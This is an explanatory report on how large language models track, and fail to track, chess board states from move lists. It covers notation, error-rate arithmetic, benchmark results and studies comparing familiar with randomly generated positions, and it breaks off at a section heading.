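# Why language models lose track of the board in long chess games

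## Chess as text and what a model must know to move

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chess players record their games as lists of moves, and websites hold many millions of these lists as plain text. The training data of a general-purpose model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini therefore contains a good deal of chess, even though nobody built the model to play. Given the first moves of a game, such a model can reply with a move and keep playing as the game continues.

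A language model may play a standard opening well and then, later in the same game, try to move a bishop that was captured ten moves earlier. Human players at a board almost never make this mistake, because even weak players can see which pieces are there. The model has only the list of moves, so it must either work out the position from that list or rely on the game's resemblance to games in its training data. Memory alone might be enough for positions so common in recorded games that the training data probably contains good replies, but most games eventually leave such positions. The questions here are how long a model can rely on memory, what it computes after that, and where the computation fails.

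Chess is convenient for studying these questions because there is always a right answer. The starting position is fixed, the rules involve no chance, and the record contains every move. Walker and Lyons (2026) point out in *Chess-World-Model* that the only real source of uncertainty is therefore whether the model has correctly worked out the position from the moves. Researchers study both general-purpose models and chess-only models, which are trained from scratch on chess data alone.

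### How a language model produces a move

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the model makes the same kind of prediction on existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't include the rules of chess, and training favors legal moves only because recorded games consist of them.

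Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer revises it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step, leaving out some details, as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l. The term a is the output of attention, which compares the vector at one position with the vectors at others and brings over a weighted mixture of what they contain. The term f comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position by itself. After the last layer, one more calculation turns the vector at the end of the text into probabilities for the next token. The vectors that the network computes along the way are its activations.

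In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. In chess, everything the next move depends on must be available at the end of the move list, either because earlier positions have already computed part of it or because the last position gathers the information itself.

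An ordinary chess program doesn't have this problem because it stores the board in a data structure, which code updates by rule. In the protocol that many of these programs use, which Stefan Meyer-Kahlen describes in *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, one command sets up a starting position on this internal board and plays the listed moves on it. A transformer has no built-in board. If it represents the board, it does so as a pattern of activations learned in training. It also has the same number of layers to compute the next token whether the list holds six moves or two hundred. A model that writes intermediate text before answering gets more passes through those layers and can write down the position to refer to, but it still has to work out the position correctly.

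### One position in three notations

The columns of a chessboard, called files, are lettered a to h from White's left. The rows, called ranks, are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. White moves first and the players alternate. A move by one player is a ply, and a full move is two plies.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained chess-only models on recorded games. The example below comes from their paper, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. Each side has made three moves. White has advanced the pawns in front of the king and queen two squares each and brought out a knight. Black has advanced the king's pawn two squares, brought out a knight and moved a pawn at the edge of the board one square.

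| Format | The example | What a reader still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| UCI notation | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 | Which piece made each move, and the position that results |
| SAN, in a PGN file | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 | Where each piece came from, and the position that results |
| FEN | r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4 | Nothing about the current position |

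Chess players normally write moves in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which gives a letter for the piece (N for knight, B for bishop, no letter for a pawn) and then the destination square. The PGN file format stores whole games in SAN, below a few lines for the players, the event and the result. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), written by readers of the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess, defines SAN, PGN and FEN.

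FEN describes a single position rather than a whole game. Its first field lists the board from rank 8 down to rank 1, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The first group, r1bqkbnr, is Black's back row with a gap where the knight on b8 used to be. The "w" after the board means White is to move, and "KQkq" means both players may still castle on either side. The dash means the last move was not a two-square pawn advance, the only move that can allow an *en passant* capture. The next number counts plies since the last pawn move or capture, and the last counts full moves.

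White's next move in the game was a bishop move from f1 to b5. UCI notation writes this as f1b5, which doesn't name the piece, so a reader has to remember that a bishop began the game on f1 and has not moved. That is easy here, but by move 40 several different pieces may have stood on the same square, and the reader can only work out which one is there now from the earlier moves. The same string can also stand for different moves. When White's king is on e1, e1g1 means castling kingside, which also moves the rook from h1 to f1, but when a rook or queen is on e1, the same string moves only that piece.

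In SAN the move is Bb5, which names the piece but omits its starting square, f1. Toshniwal and colleagues chose UCI notation for their experiments partly because a lone "B" after these six plies could refer to the bishop on c1 or the one on f1. The destination usually shows which bishop is meant, but only to a reader who knows where both are. Both knights in this position can reach d2, however, so SAN requires an extra letter, Nbd2 or Nfd2, to tell them apart.

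Whether a move needs the extra letter can depend on the rest of the board. The 1994 standard gives an example with white knights on c3 and g1 and an empty square on e2. If both knights can legally move to e2, the moves are written Nce2 and Nge2. But if White's king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the knight on c3 cannot move because it would expose the king to check. Only the knight on g1 can then reach e2, so the move is written Ne2, and a reader has to know about the bishop to tell which knight moved. SAN marks captures with "x" and checks with "+", which UCI notation does not, but neither format records where all the pieces are.

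### What a legal move requires

Toshniwal and colleagues break the problem into four parts, and the example position shows each of them. A model has to infer that it is White's turn. In UCI notation, it must work out that the number of plies so far is even; in PGN, the move numbers help. It has to represent where both sides' pieces are. It has to pick a white piece that can move. The rook on h1 can, because the knight has left g1, but the rook on a1 cannot. Finally, it has to move that piece to a legal square. The bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6, and the knight on f3 can go to d2, g1, h4 or g5, or capture the pawn on e5.

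White has 36 legal moves. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 ways to pair a start square with a destination, so a model that chose pairs at random would pick a legal move less than 1% of the time.

The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), defines a legal move in a single article of the Laws of Chess. A piece may not land on another of its own colour, and no move may leave the player's own king under attack. Bishops, rooks and queens may not pass over other pieces. Castling and *en passant* are harder to follow from a move list because they depend on earlier moves as well as the current position. A player whose king has moved may not castle for the rest of the game, even if the king has returned to its original square. A pawn that has just advanced two squares can sometimes be captured *en passant*, as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move.

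In this report, "board state" means which piece stands on each square, plus the side to move, castling rights and *en passant* rights. State tracking means working out the current board state from the list of moves so far.

A legal move is weaker evidence of state tracking than it may seem. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, Bb5 is a standard reply for White. A model that had memorized only that reply would also write Bb5 one move later, in the example position, where it is still legal. After 3. d4, Black usually captures the pawn and White takes back with the knight (3. ... exd4 4. Nxd4). In the example Black played 3. ... h6 instead, so the two move lists differ by a single ply. A model that still wrote Nxd4 from memory would be making an illegal move, because White's own pawn is on d4.

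### Tracking a board and being given one

A model given only a game's earlier moves has to work out the current position and then apply the rules to choose its next move. A model given a FEN, a text description of the position, only has to apply the rules. Many accounts of language models at chess don't separate these two tasks, which makes it hard to tell from a bad result what went wrong.

*ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions, separately tests whether a model can read a position, apply the rules and update the board. Some tasks supply a FEN and ask which pieces are on the board or which squares a given piece attacks. Others supply a FEN and ask for the legal moves. Another group supplies a starting FEN and a sequence of 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 moves, and asks for the resulting FEN. A model could do well on the legal-move questions but badly on the move sequences, which would suggest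 that it has trouble updating the board rather than applying the rules.

Walker and Lyons isolate tracking more completely because their models never choose a move. After every ply, the models must output the whole state as 64 labels for the squares and 11 for everything else, including FEN's two counters. The benchmark measures exact-state accuracy, the share of positions in which every label is correct. Studies of play more often use the legal-move rate, the share of proposed moves that the rules allow in the true position. This measure is much more forgiving. A model whose internal board still had Black's pawn on h7 in the example could play Bb5, and the move would count as legal despite the mistake.

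Both measures also depend on which games go into the test. Walker and Lyons warn that a model may succeed on human games by relying on memorised openings and likely arrangements of pieces. They therefore add random legal play, in which each move is chosen uniformly from the legal moves. These games follow the same rules but soon stop resembling anything people play.

If a model can write out the board correctly, that is strong evidence that it is tracking the position. But an incorrect board does not prove that tracking failed, according to *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), because the model may have made a mistake in formatting or generating the text. Small mistakes matter in FEN, where writing a 4 in place of a 3 shifts every later piece on that rank.

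### Four possible causes

A model could come to write Nxd4 in the example position in at least four ways, and the move would look the same in each case.

The model may never have computed the board correctly. It may have lost track of the white pawn on d4 while processing the moves, perhaps because that pawn is gone by this point in most training games with the same opening. If this is the usual cause of mistakes, they should become more common as games get longer or more unusual, and most should disappear when the model receives the correct position.

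The model may also have represented the board correctly but chosen a move that didn't fit it. Its activations could encode a white pawn on d4 while a remembered sequence, in which the knight recaptures on that square, had more influence on the output. This is very hard to distinguish from a tracking failure from its moves alone.

A model may also have the correct board but apply the rules badly. For example, when playing White, it may correctly place a white pawn on d4 but fail to rule out capturing it. Such errors should persist even when the model is given the FEN. Sorting illegal moves by type is of limited help in identifying the cause. Toshniwal and colleagues observe that when a model slides a bishop through a pawn, it may have lost track of the pawn, or it may not have learned that the path must be clear.

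The fourth candidate explanation is imitation of weak play. Training rewards a model for predicting the likely next move, not the best one, so if the game so far looks like a beginner's, the correct prediction is a beginner's move. This explains blunders more easily than illegal moves, which are very rare in databases of finished games. However, general-purpose models also learn from less carefully edited text, which includes misprints and garbled game records. If imitation matters, evidence about the players' strength should change a model's moves even when the position stays the same.

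These are hypotheses, and more than one may be true of the same model or even the same game. Records of play and tests that supply the board can count against some of them. But researchers have to look inside the network to tell whether a model never represented the board or represented it and didn't use it. They have two main tools for this. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a fact, such as which piece is on d4, from the model's activations. An intervention changes the activations during a run, for instance to remove that piece from the model's representation of the board, to test whether the output changes as predicted.

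## How games by general-purpose models break down

People began playing chess against ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in late 2022, and the games that spread most widely were comic ones full of illegal moves. In 2023 a chess player posted *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* to show that ChatGPT's play depended heavily on the prompt. The player told the model that it was a grandmaster playing black, asked for only its next move, and pasted in the full record of the game before every move. With this prompt ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, played legally for about 20 to 30 moves before its play tended to break down.

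The player estimated ChatGPT's strength at around 1000 Elo. Elo ratings estimate strength from results against other rated players, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. This is a modest rating, but ChatGPT was in effect playing blindfold, since it received only the moves.

### Four games by GPT-3.5

The post includes every game the player tried with GPT-3.5, and four of them used this prompt. In the first, the player chose a bizarre opening, and ChatGPT won by checkmate on move 19. It also beat the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish in 22 moves. The other two games, against slightly stronger levels, ended with illegal moves. In one, ChatGPT was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. In the other, it tried to move a rook through its own pawn on move 20. Generating a new reply didn't help in either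 case, so the errors probably came from those positions rather than from random sampling.

The first game is evidence that ChatGPT was not recalling whole games, because nobody else is likely to have played those 19 moves. The player also concluded that it had fully learned the rules and was not relying on shallow patterns, but a model could get that far with a method cruder than tracking the board. A commenter on the post pointed out that most pieces can be located from the game record itself. For example, the last knight move usually shows where a knight is. This shortcut works well while most pieces have moved once or not at all. It becomes less reliable later, when the record lists several squares for the same piece. SAN also never states which piece a capture removed, so the last bishop move in the record may belong to a bishop that was captured ten moves ago.

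The player also tried two games in an ordinary conversational style, and ChatGPT could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one and move 14 in the other. The comparison is loose because the openings and opponents varied, but the difference is large for a change that gave the model no new information about the game. A fixed limit on how many moves GPT-3.5 could follow therefore cannot explain all of the failures in conversation.

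GPT-4 depended less on the prompt. It won a conversational game in 24 moves and then failed to recognize that it had given checkmate, even when the player asked what to do next. In another game, with the full record in the prompt, it captured *en passant* correctly on move 7. Against a stronger level of Stockfish, it started writing moves for both sides at move 29, although the player had asked only for its own. The player showed only a selection of the GPT-4 games, so we can't calculate an error rate from them.

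### The exception among OpenAI's models

According to a correction now at the top of the 2023 post, another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, could consistently play legal moves at around 1800 to 2000 Elo. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, also gives a figure of 1800 and remarks that the model learned this from text scraped off the internet. In tests by Nicholas Carlini, Mathieu Acher and the blogger Dynomight in 2023 and 2024, the model played far better than chat models, including GPT-4, which was better at most other things.

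The prompt format is one likely reason. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which continues the text it is given. A user can give it the top of a PGN file and a list of moves, and the most natural continuation is another move. A chat model receives the same list inside a conversation, where recorded games seldom appear. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarizes Dynomight's later experiments, which support this explanation. GPT-4o, a chat model, played better when the prompt included examples of the task and when the model repeated all the earlier moves before choosing a new one.

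Repeating the moves could help by making the text look more like a game record or by giving the model more passes through its layers before it answers. A chess player raised both possibilities in a 2023 post and suspected that the network was storing a version of the current position at each point in the record. Better play after the moves are repeated doesn't show which effect was responsible.

Chat tuning is another possible cause. Companies train chat models further on conversations and on ratings of their answers, which may weaken the chess skill the models learned from game records or make it harder to elicit. GPT-4o kept at least some of that skill, since prompting alone improved its play. It is unclear how much the tuning hurt play, because the completion model and the chat models differed in both their training and how users had to prompt them.

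Training data may explain why some companies' models play chess better than others'. Willison cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's pretraining data included games in PGN, only from players rated 1800 or higher. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that in 2023 neither Claude nor Meta's Llama 2 13B could play legally with either style of prompt. A good supply of games would help a model play legally, but it doesn't readily explain why one OpenAI model plays so much better than another, unless their training data also differed.

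Even the exceptional model played unevenly. A commenter on the same post, rated somewhere in the 1900s, lost more games to it than they won. But in one game the commenter chose an unconventional opening and kept the position closed, and the model looked no stronger than the chat versions. One game can't establish that a model depends on familiar positions, but Leonard Pleiss and colleagues have since studied this systematically.

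Another commenter marched the white king up the board from move 2, and the model brought its own king out to meet it (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 Ke7 3. Ke3 Ke6). White gave checkmate on move 9. All of the model's moves were legal, though most were terrible. White's opening makes the record look like two people playing for fun, so imitation of such games explains the model's play better than losing track of the board does.

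### How a constant error rate produces late failures

A model that is equally unreliable on every turn can still make its first illegal move late in a game, so an illegal move on turn 25 doesn't show that the model had lost track of the board by then. If each move it proposes has the same probability *r* of being legal, regardless of what came before, the chance that its first *N* moves are all legal is *r* to the power *N*.

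| Legal-move rate on each turn | 20 moves with none illegal | 40 moves with none illegal | Turn by which half the games have an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 1% | 7 |
| 97% | 54% | 30% | 23 |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 69 |
| 99.8% | 96% | 92% | 347 |

If each move has a constant 97% chance of being legal, only about 30% of 40-move sequences are free of illegal moves, compared with about 92% when the chance is 99.8%. A small improvement per move can therefore look like a new ability to finish games. At the 97% rate, a model would typically play a legal opening and make its first illegal move between moves 20 and 29, as the early reports describe.

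The four GPT-3.5 games with the full record are consistent with this. ChatGPT proposed 94 moves in them, and about 98% were legal. The two illegal moves came late, on moves 20 and 33. However, 34 of the 94 proposals came after move 15, so two errors placed at random would both come after move 15 about one time in eight. The record is too short to show that ChatGPT became less reliable as the games went on.

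To show that, a study needs the error rate at each move number: the number of illegal proposals on move *n*, divided by the number of games that reached move *n*. If this rate is *h*(*n*), the chance of a clean game of *N* moves is

(1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*N*))

and the constant-rate calculation is the special case in which every *h*(*n*) is the same. The division matters because fewer games reach move 50 than move 10, and those that do may differ from the rest. They may be closer games, for instance, or they may simply be games in which the model had made no fatal error so far.

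A rising *h*(*n*) would not show that the model had become worse at following moves. For example, a model that updated its board after every ply and made a lasting mistake in 0.5% of updates would have a wrong board in about 10% of games after 20 plies and about 33% after 80. If a wrong board led to an illegal move one time in ten, the illegal-move rate would rise from about 1% on move 10 to over 3% on move 40. The rate would rise because lasting mistakes accumulate, even though the model updated the board as accurately at the end of the game as at the beginning.

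### Asking for the position itself

A researcher can avoid some of this by giving a model a list of moves and asking where the pieces are. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN, a 2025 benchmark, does this with general-purpose models. Walker and Lyons describe it as testing whether a model can reconstruct the exact final position from a move sequence. The researcher can then vary the game length without the model having to play through dozens of turns first. However, exact-match scoring counts a board with one pawn on the wrong square as a failure, the same as a board with half the pieces missing.

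To distinguish such cases, Romain Harang and colleagues at the University of Tokyo score a predicted board by comparing its legal moves with those of the true board. They point out in *Tracking World States with Language Models* that counting correct squares doesn't work well, because a board missing one of its kings can still have more than 98% of its squares right.

For one version of the score, a program starts from the predicted board, plays *m* random legal moves, and checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true board. Precision is the share of sequences that pass. Recall is the share that pass when the program starts from the true board and checks against the predicted one. If a model leaves out White's pawn on d4 in the example position from the previous section, the knight on f3 can move to d4 on the predicted board. The pawn blocks that move on the true board, so precision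 falls. Recall falls as well, because the pawn can capture on e5 on the true board but is missing from the predicted one.

Harang and colleagues split 10,000 games from the chess site Lichess into groups of 2,000 and cut the games in each group to a different length, between 5 and 50 moves. They gave GPT-4o the PGN of each game and asked for the position in FEN. With sequences of four moves, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest.

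These averages are easy to misread because one error can invalidate many sequences, and longer sequences leave more room for error. If the chance *p* of a legal move were the same at every step, the score for *m* moves would be *p* to the power *m*. A score of 0.6 over four moves would then mean about 88% per move, and 0.015 would mean about 35%. In practice, *p* varies between boards, so the low average could also come from a few good boards among many useless ones. A FEN with the wrong side to move would score zero even if every piece were placed correctly.

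The paper also reports that the probability of a legal next move stays near one, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.015 unless nearly all the errors appear on the second, third or fourth move of each sequence. But the decline over game length is much too large to dismiss, and it can't come from illegal moves accumulating over many turns, because GPT-4o answered only once per game. The decline is consistent with a model whose board contains more mistakes after more plies, whether or not individual updates become less reliable.

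The experiment doesn't show how much of the position GPT-4o tracked but failed to write down. Harang and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to whether it includes intermediate reasoning steps. Some models may also have trouble with FEN itself. When a commenter on the 2023 post asked GPT-3.5 to keep a FEN during a game, it had trouble maintaining a correct one from the start and made its first illegal move on move 7. Models in *ChessArena* (2025) also reconstructed the board with notably low accuracy in blindfold games. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its scores are not a reliable guide to how current models perform.

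### Better models and higher ratings

By 2025 some general-purpose models could finish games. That August, Kaggle, Google's data science platform, held a chess exhibition between language models. According to The Spectator's *llm chess*, the models played sensible openings and made serious errors later, but most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

*Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* reports a similar result from a strong amateur who played one game against each major model. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 completed a game without hallucinating, and R1 lost too quickly for its result to mean much. The best player was o4-mini, whose moves were close to optimal until it hallucinated after 15 moves. One game per model is only anecdotal evidence, but o4-mini's game shows that a model can play well right up to the point where it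 breaks down.

Ratings have since risen considerably. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) cites an October 27, 2026 snapshot of ChessBench, a ranking site that calculates ratings from game results. The snapshot lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1745 Elo on its XHigh setting and 1531 on High. That gap gives XHigh an expected score of about 77% against High, so the model plays considerably better when it can reason for longer. It might use the extra reasoning to check the board, look further ahead, or both.

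How much we can learn from the ratings about state tracking depends on whether the models are given the board. Pricope groups ChessBench with tests in which a model continues from a supplied history. That description fits a list of moves, but it doesn't rule out a board alongside the list. Astra's rating of 1745 is therefore good evidence of chess strength but weak evidence that it can follow a game from moves alone. Models can also struggle to find good moves when they are given the board. In December 2025, the best frontier model still scored below 40% on a set of puzzles from Epoch AI (2025) that gives the position as a FEN and asks for the single best move.

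*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a post on a York University site, makes the more dramatic claim about ChessBench that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. The post is a summary that Claude wrote after disputing the poster's thesis and then giving way over several rounds of argument. It doesn't give the version of Opus or the number of moves in the test, and the result remains unconfirmed.

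The 8% figure also may not describe ordinary play. If each move had an 8% chance of being legal, a model would get through three moves about once in 2,000 games. Yet the longer version of the summary, *ChessBench* (2026), gives another Claude model, Fable 5, a "coherence" score of 0.764. That score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move, so Fable 5 must have played at least 76% of its games without an illegal move. An old model, an unusual prompt or a problem with the answer format could each produce a figure as low as 8%.

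Even if the rise is real, it doesn't show what the summary claims. With a list of legal moves, the model no longer has to track the pieces or apply the rules, so an improvement can't show which of the two it was failing at. At 73%, more than a quarter of its moves would still be illegal when it only had to copy one from the list, and neither losing track of the board nor misunderstanding the rules explains that.

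The coherence scores are more useful, if they were copied correctly into the summary. The highest in July 2026 was GPT-5.4's 0.915. If games last 40 moves per side and the error rate is constant, that corresponds to about 99.8% legal moves. But GPT-5.4 ranked fourth by Elo, at 1029, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, at 1149, with a coherence of 0.810. Fewer illegal moves did not always mean stronger play, which counts against the summary's argument that models have weak ratings because they lose track of the board.

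Pricope's own experiments, with GPT-6 Astra on its High setting, involve a harder kind of tracking. The model sees a position and has to work out how a game could have reached it, sometimes dozens of plies back. Its final answer was wrong or incomplete in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope selected the 12 problems partly because the model had failed on them, so these numbers don't measure its general ability. In one error, Astra treated a fact about one moment in the game as true of an earlier one. It claimed that a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path from e8 to h5, but in the solution the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there.

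### Illegal moves with the board in view

A large tournament on Kaggle provides better evidence on the timing of errors. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play 40 games against each opponent. On each turn the model receives the current FEN and the full move history in PGN, but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, it is told only that the move is invalid. It may try again up to three times, and a fourth failure loses the game.

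This design captures more than a count of moves until the first mistake, because a game can continue after an illegal proposal and the record includes what happens next. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in the later stages of games. Weaker models in particular made significantly more illegal moves as the game progressed. A constant error rate would instead produce more errors early on, because fewer games reach a fiftieth move than a tenth.

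The models received the correct board on every turn, so failing to work out the position from the moves can't be the whole explanation. They may have misread the FEN, applied the rules badly, or followed a pattern from the move history in the prompt. None of these problems would obviously cause more errors later in a game, but the positions also change. Stockfish analysis showed that the models were roughly level in the opening and that the weaker ones fell behind from the middle of the game. A losing player faces more threats to the king, and a player in check has very few legal replies, so a natural-looking move is more likely to be illegal. The retry count includes badly formatted moves as well as illegal ones.

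The tournament rated Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 236. It sets its weakest model's rating to zero, so these ratings only compare the entrants with one another. They are not on the usual scale and don't directly measure how well any entrant would do on ChessBench.

The models also all favored the same opening, the Sicilian Defense, in which Black answers 1. e4 with c5. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament in which each side's first move came from one of 20 popular openings, and the models' overall ranking stayed much the same. The set openings made play more varied, and because all 20 are common in recorded games, the positions were still close to ones the models had likely seen in training.

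## Familiar and unfamiliar positions compared

A model can play common openings, like the 20 in the Kaggle tournament, from memory alone. To see how models do without that help, researchers have given them positions that almost nobody has seen, and the results depend heavily on the model.

### How training reproduces an opening

At every move of every recorded game, training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the player actually chose. Suppose the move list *c* occurs *N* times in the training data, and move *m* comes next in *n*(*m*) of those games. The total penalty at this point is

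L(c) = − Σ n(m) log p(m | c)

where p(m | c) is the model's probability for *m* and the sum runs over all moves. The total is smallest when p(m | c) = n(m)/N, so training pushes the model to predict each move as often as players chose it.

In a popular opening, players mostly choose from very few moves. The Ruy Lopez begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. According to 365Chess' *Master the Ruy Lopez Opening*, 179,064 games in the site's database start this way. Black continues with 3. ... a6 in 124,933 of them and with 3. ... Nf6 in another 25,845, so two replies cover 84% of the games. The pawn move attacks White's bishop, but a model can predict it without representing the attack or even the bishop's position. A lookup table of move lists and counts would predict the same legal move.

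Two other pages on the site, 365Chess' *C70* and 365Chess' *C97*, give counts further along one main line.

| Last move played | Plies so far | Games in the database | Most common next move | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Bb5 | 5 | 179,064 | 3. ... a6 | 70% |
| 4. Ba4 | 7 | 107,074 | 4. ... Nf6 | 85% |
| 11. ... Qc7 | 22 | 6,685 | 12. Nbd2 | 85% |

The first count dates from June 2026 and the other two from July 2025, so the comparison is approximate. The number of games falls by 96% over 17 plies, or about 18% per ply, even though this is one of the most popular openings in chess. The rate is similar in Lichess's larger database, where, according to Chessiverse's *Ruy Lopez, Closed Defense*, about 3 million games reach the position after Black's fifth move and about 1 million reach the position after Black's eighth, a loss of 17% per ply.

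The next move is easy to guess while the players stay on the main line, but once one of them leaves it, almost no example games remain. At move 12, where 5,671 games continue with Nbd2, only two continue with Qe2. Only eight games have the odd-looking 3...h6.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, measured how soon strong play reaches positions that don't appear in recorded games. They simulated 50 games in which both sides chose among Stockfish's top three moves, and looked up every position in a Lichess database of more than 2.7 million master games. After move nine, the positions were no longer in the database. Karvonen likewise found that 100 sampled games were all new by the tenth turn.

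Memory can still help after that, because a model may reproduce fragments of games as well as whole openings. In the Ruy Lopez, White often brings a knight from b1 to g3 by way of d2 and f1. A model trained on many examples of this may write Nf1 soon after Nbd2 in a game that is otherwise new. The move is usually legal because White has castled and then moved the rook from f1 to e1. But in the Worrall Attack, White plays the queen to e2 instead of moving the rook, and Nf1 is illegal as long as the rook stays on f1.

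The most likely move also depends on who is playing. After Black's eighth move in the same line, players rated 1000 on Lichess choose 9. d4 in 73.7% of games, while players rated 2500 choose 9. h3 in 84.5%, according to Chessiverse's *Ruy Lopez*. To predict well, a model therefore has to estimate the players' strength from the ratings at the top of a PGN file or from the moves themselves. This is a mild form of the imitation effect, since both moves are playable.

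### The same position by another route

Two different move lists can lead to the same position, which chess players call a transposition. In a short example from the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the moves d4, d5, c4 and c4, d5, d4 put the same pawns on the same squares. In a longer example from the Ruy Lopez, the main line in the 365Chess guide runs 7. Bb3 d6 8. c3 O-O, while the site's *C97* page has 7. Bb3 O-O 8. c3 d6. Black makes the same two moves in the opposite order, and the position after move 8 is the same.

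A model that relies on matching text has to learn these as two separate lines, while a model that tracks the board can treat them as one. If s(c) is the board state after the move list *c*, a model that chose its moves from the board alone would satisfy

p(m | c) = p(m | c′) whenever s(c) = s(c′)

for every move *m*. A model can track the board perfectly and still break this rule, because the order of moves may say something about the players. It is therefore better to compare legality, which depends only on the board state.

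The most useful comparison is between a common and a rare route to the same position. If a model moves legally after the common route but often illegally after the rare one, it was relying on the text. Legal moves after both are evidence that it tracks the board, provided the training data contains few examples of the rare route. The opposite test uses two move lists that look almost the same but lead to different positions, like the games with 3. ... exd4 and 3. ... h6 described earlier. A model that matches text will tend to treat them alike.

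A test like this needs a definition of "the same position". *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that was meant to save computation by reusing its analysis of transpositions. Castling rights, *en passant* rights, the number of plies since the last pawn move or capture, and earlier repetitions can all affect the result of a game. Once the program required all of these to match, most of the apparent transpositions no longer counted as the same position. A test of legality can be less strict. In the Ruy Lopez example, the ply count is 1 after the first move order and 0 after the second, but the same moves are legal.

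Transpositions also complicate the counts in databases. In *Chess Opening Explorer*, 1,511 games reach one Ruy Lopez position after Black's fifth move, yet the games listed under White's replies add up to 2,382, probably because the site counts every game that reaches the later position, whatever the order of moves. A language model learns from the text of games, so a position that looks common in a database may be much less familiar to the model when it is reached by one particular order of moves.

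### General-purpose models on unfamiliar boards

Pleiss and colleagues and a team led by Anna Mészáros gave their models each position as a FEN, which leaves out the order of moves. Both studies therefore test whether a model can read a board and apply the rules to it, not whether it can keep track of the board as moves are played.

Pleiss and colleagues assembled three groups of 500 positions. For the familiar group, they searched outward from the starting position, kept every position that occurs in at least 1,000 master games, and stopped once they had 500. This search reaches the earliest positions first, so nearly all the pieces are still on the board. White has an average of 38.98 out of 39 points of material, on the usual scale where a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine.

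Pleiss and colleagues made the middle group by playing ten random legal moves for each side and discarding any position that appeared in the database. Other researchers also use random legal play to test tracking, but they supply the moves instead of the position. For the last group, Pleiss and colleagues placed the two kings and up to ten more pieces per side on random squares. They kept only boards that had a legal move, had no match in the Lichess database, and were valid according to python-chess, a standard chess library.

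The prompt was to give the best move in both SAN and UCI notation, then justify it in up to three sentences. Because the justification comes after the move, only reasoning done before the move can help a model choose it.

| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal moves, common positions | Illegal moves, after 20 random plies | Illegal moves, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
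| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT rows use the models' UCI answers. The main analysis uses SAN and finds the same pattern.

In every row, the error rate is highest on the random boards. The GPT models improved much faster on familiar positions than on unfamiliar ones. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, illegal moves fell from 14.4% to 3.0% in common positions but only from 67.6% to 65.0% on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues projected from the early generations that progress in unfamiliar positions would almost stop, but warned that two steps between generations are limited evidence for a forecast. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, and the labs have since released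 several stronger ones.

One of the common positions is the Ruy Lopez after 3. Bb5. GPT-4o and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both answered 3. ... a6, the most popular reply. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose 3. ... Nd4, a rarer but well-known move. GPT-3.5 tried to move its queen to c8, where its own bishop stands.

### What reasoning changed

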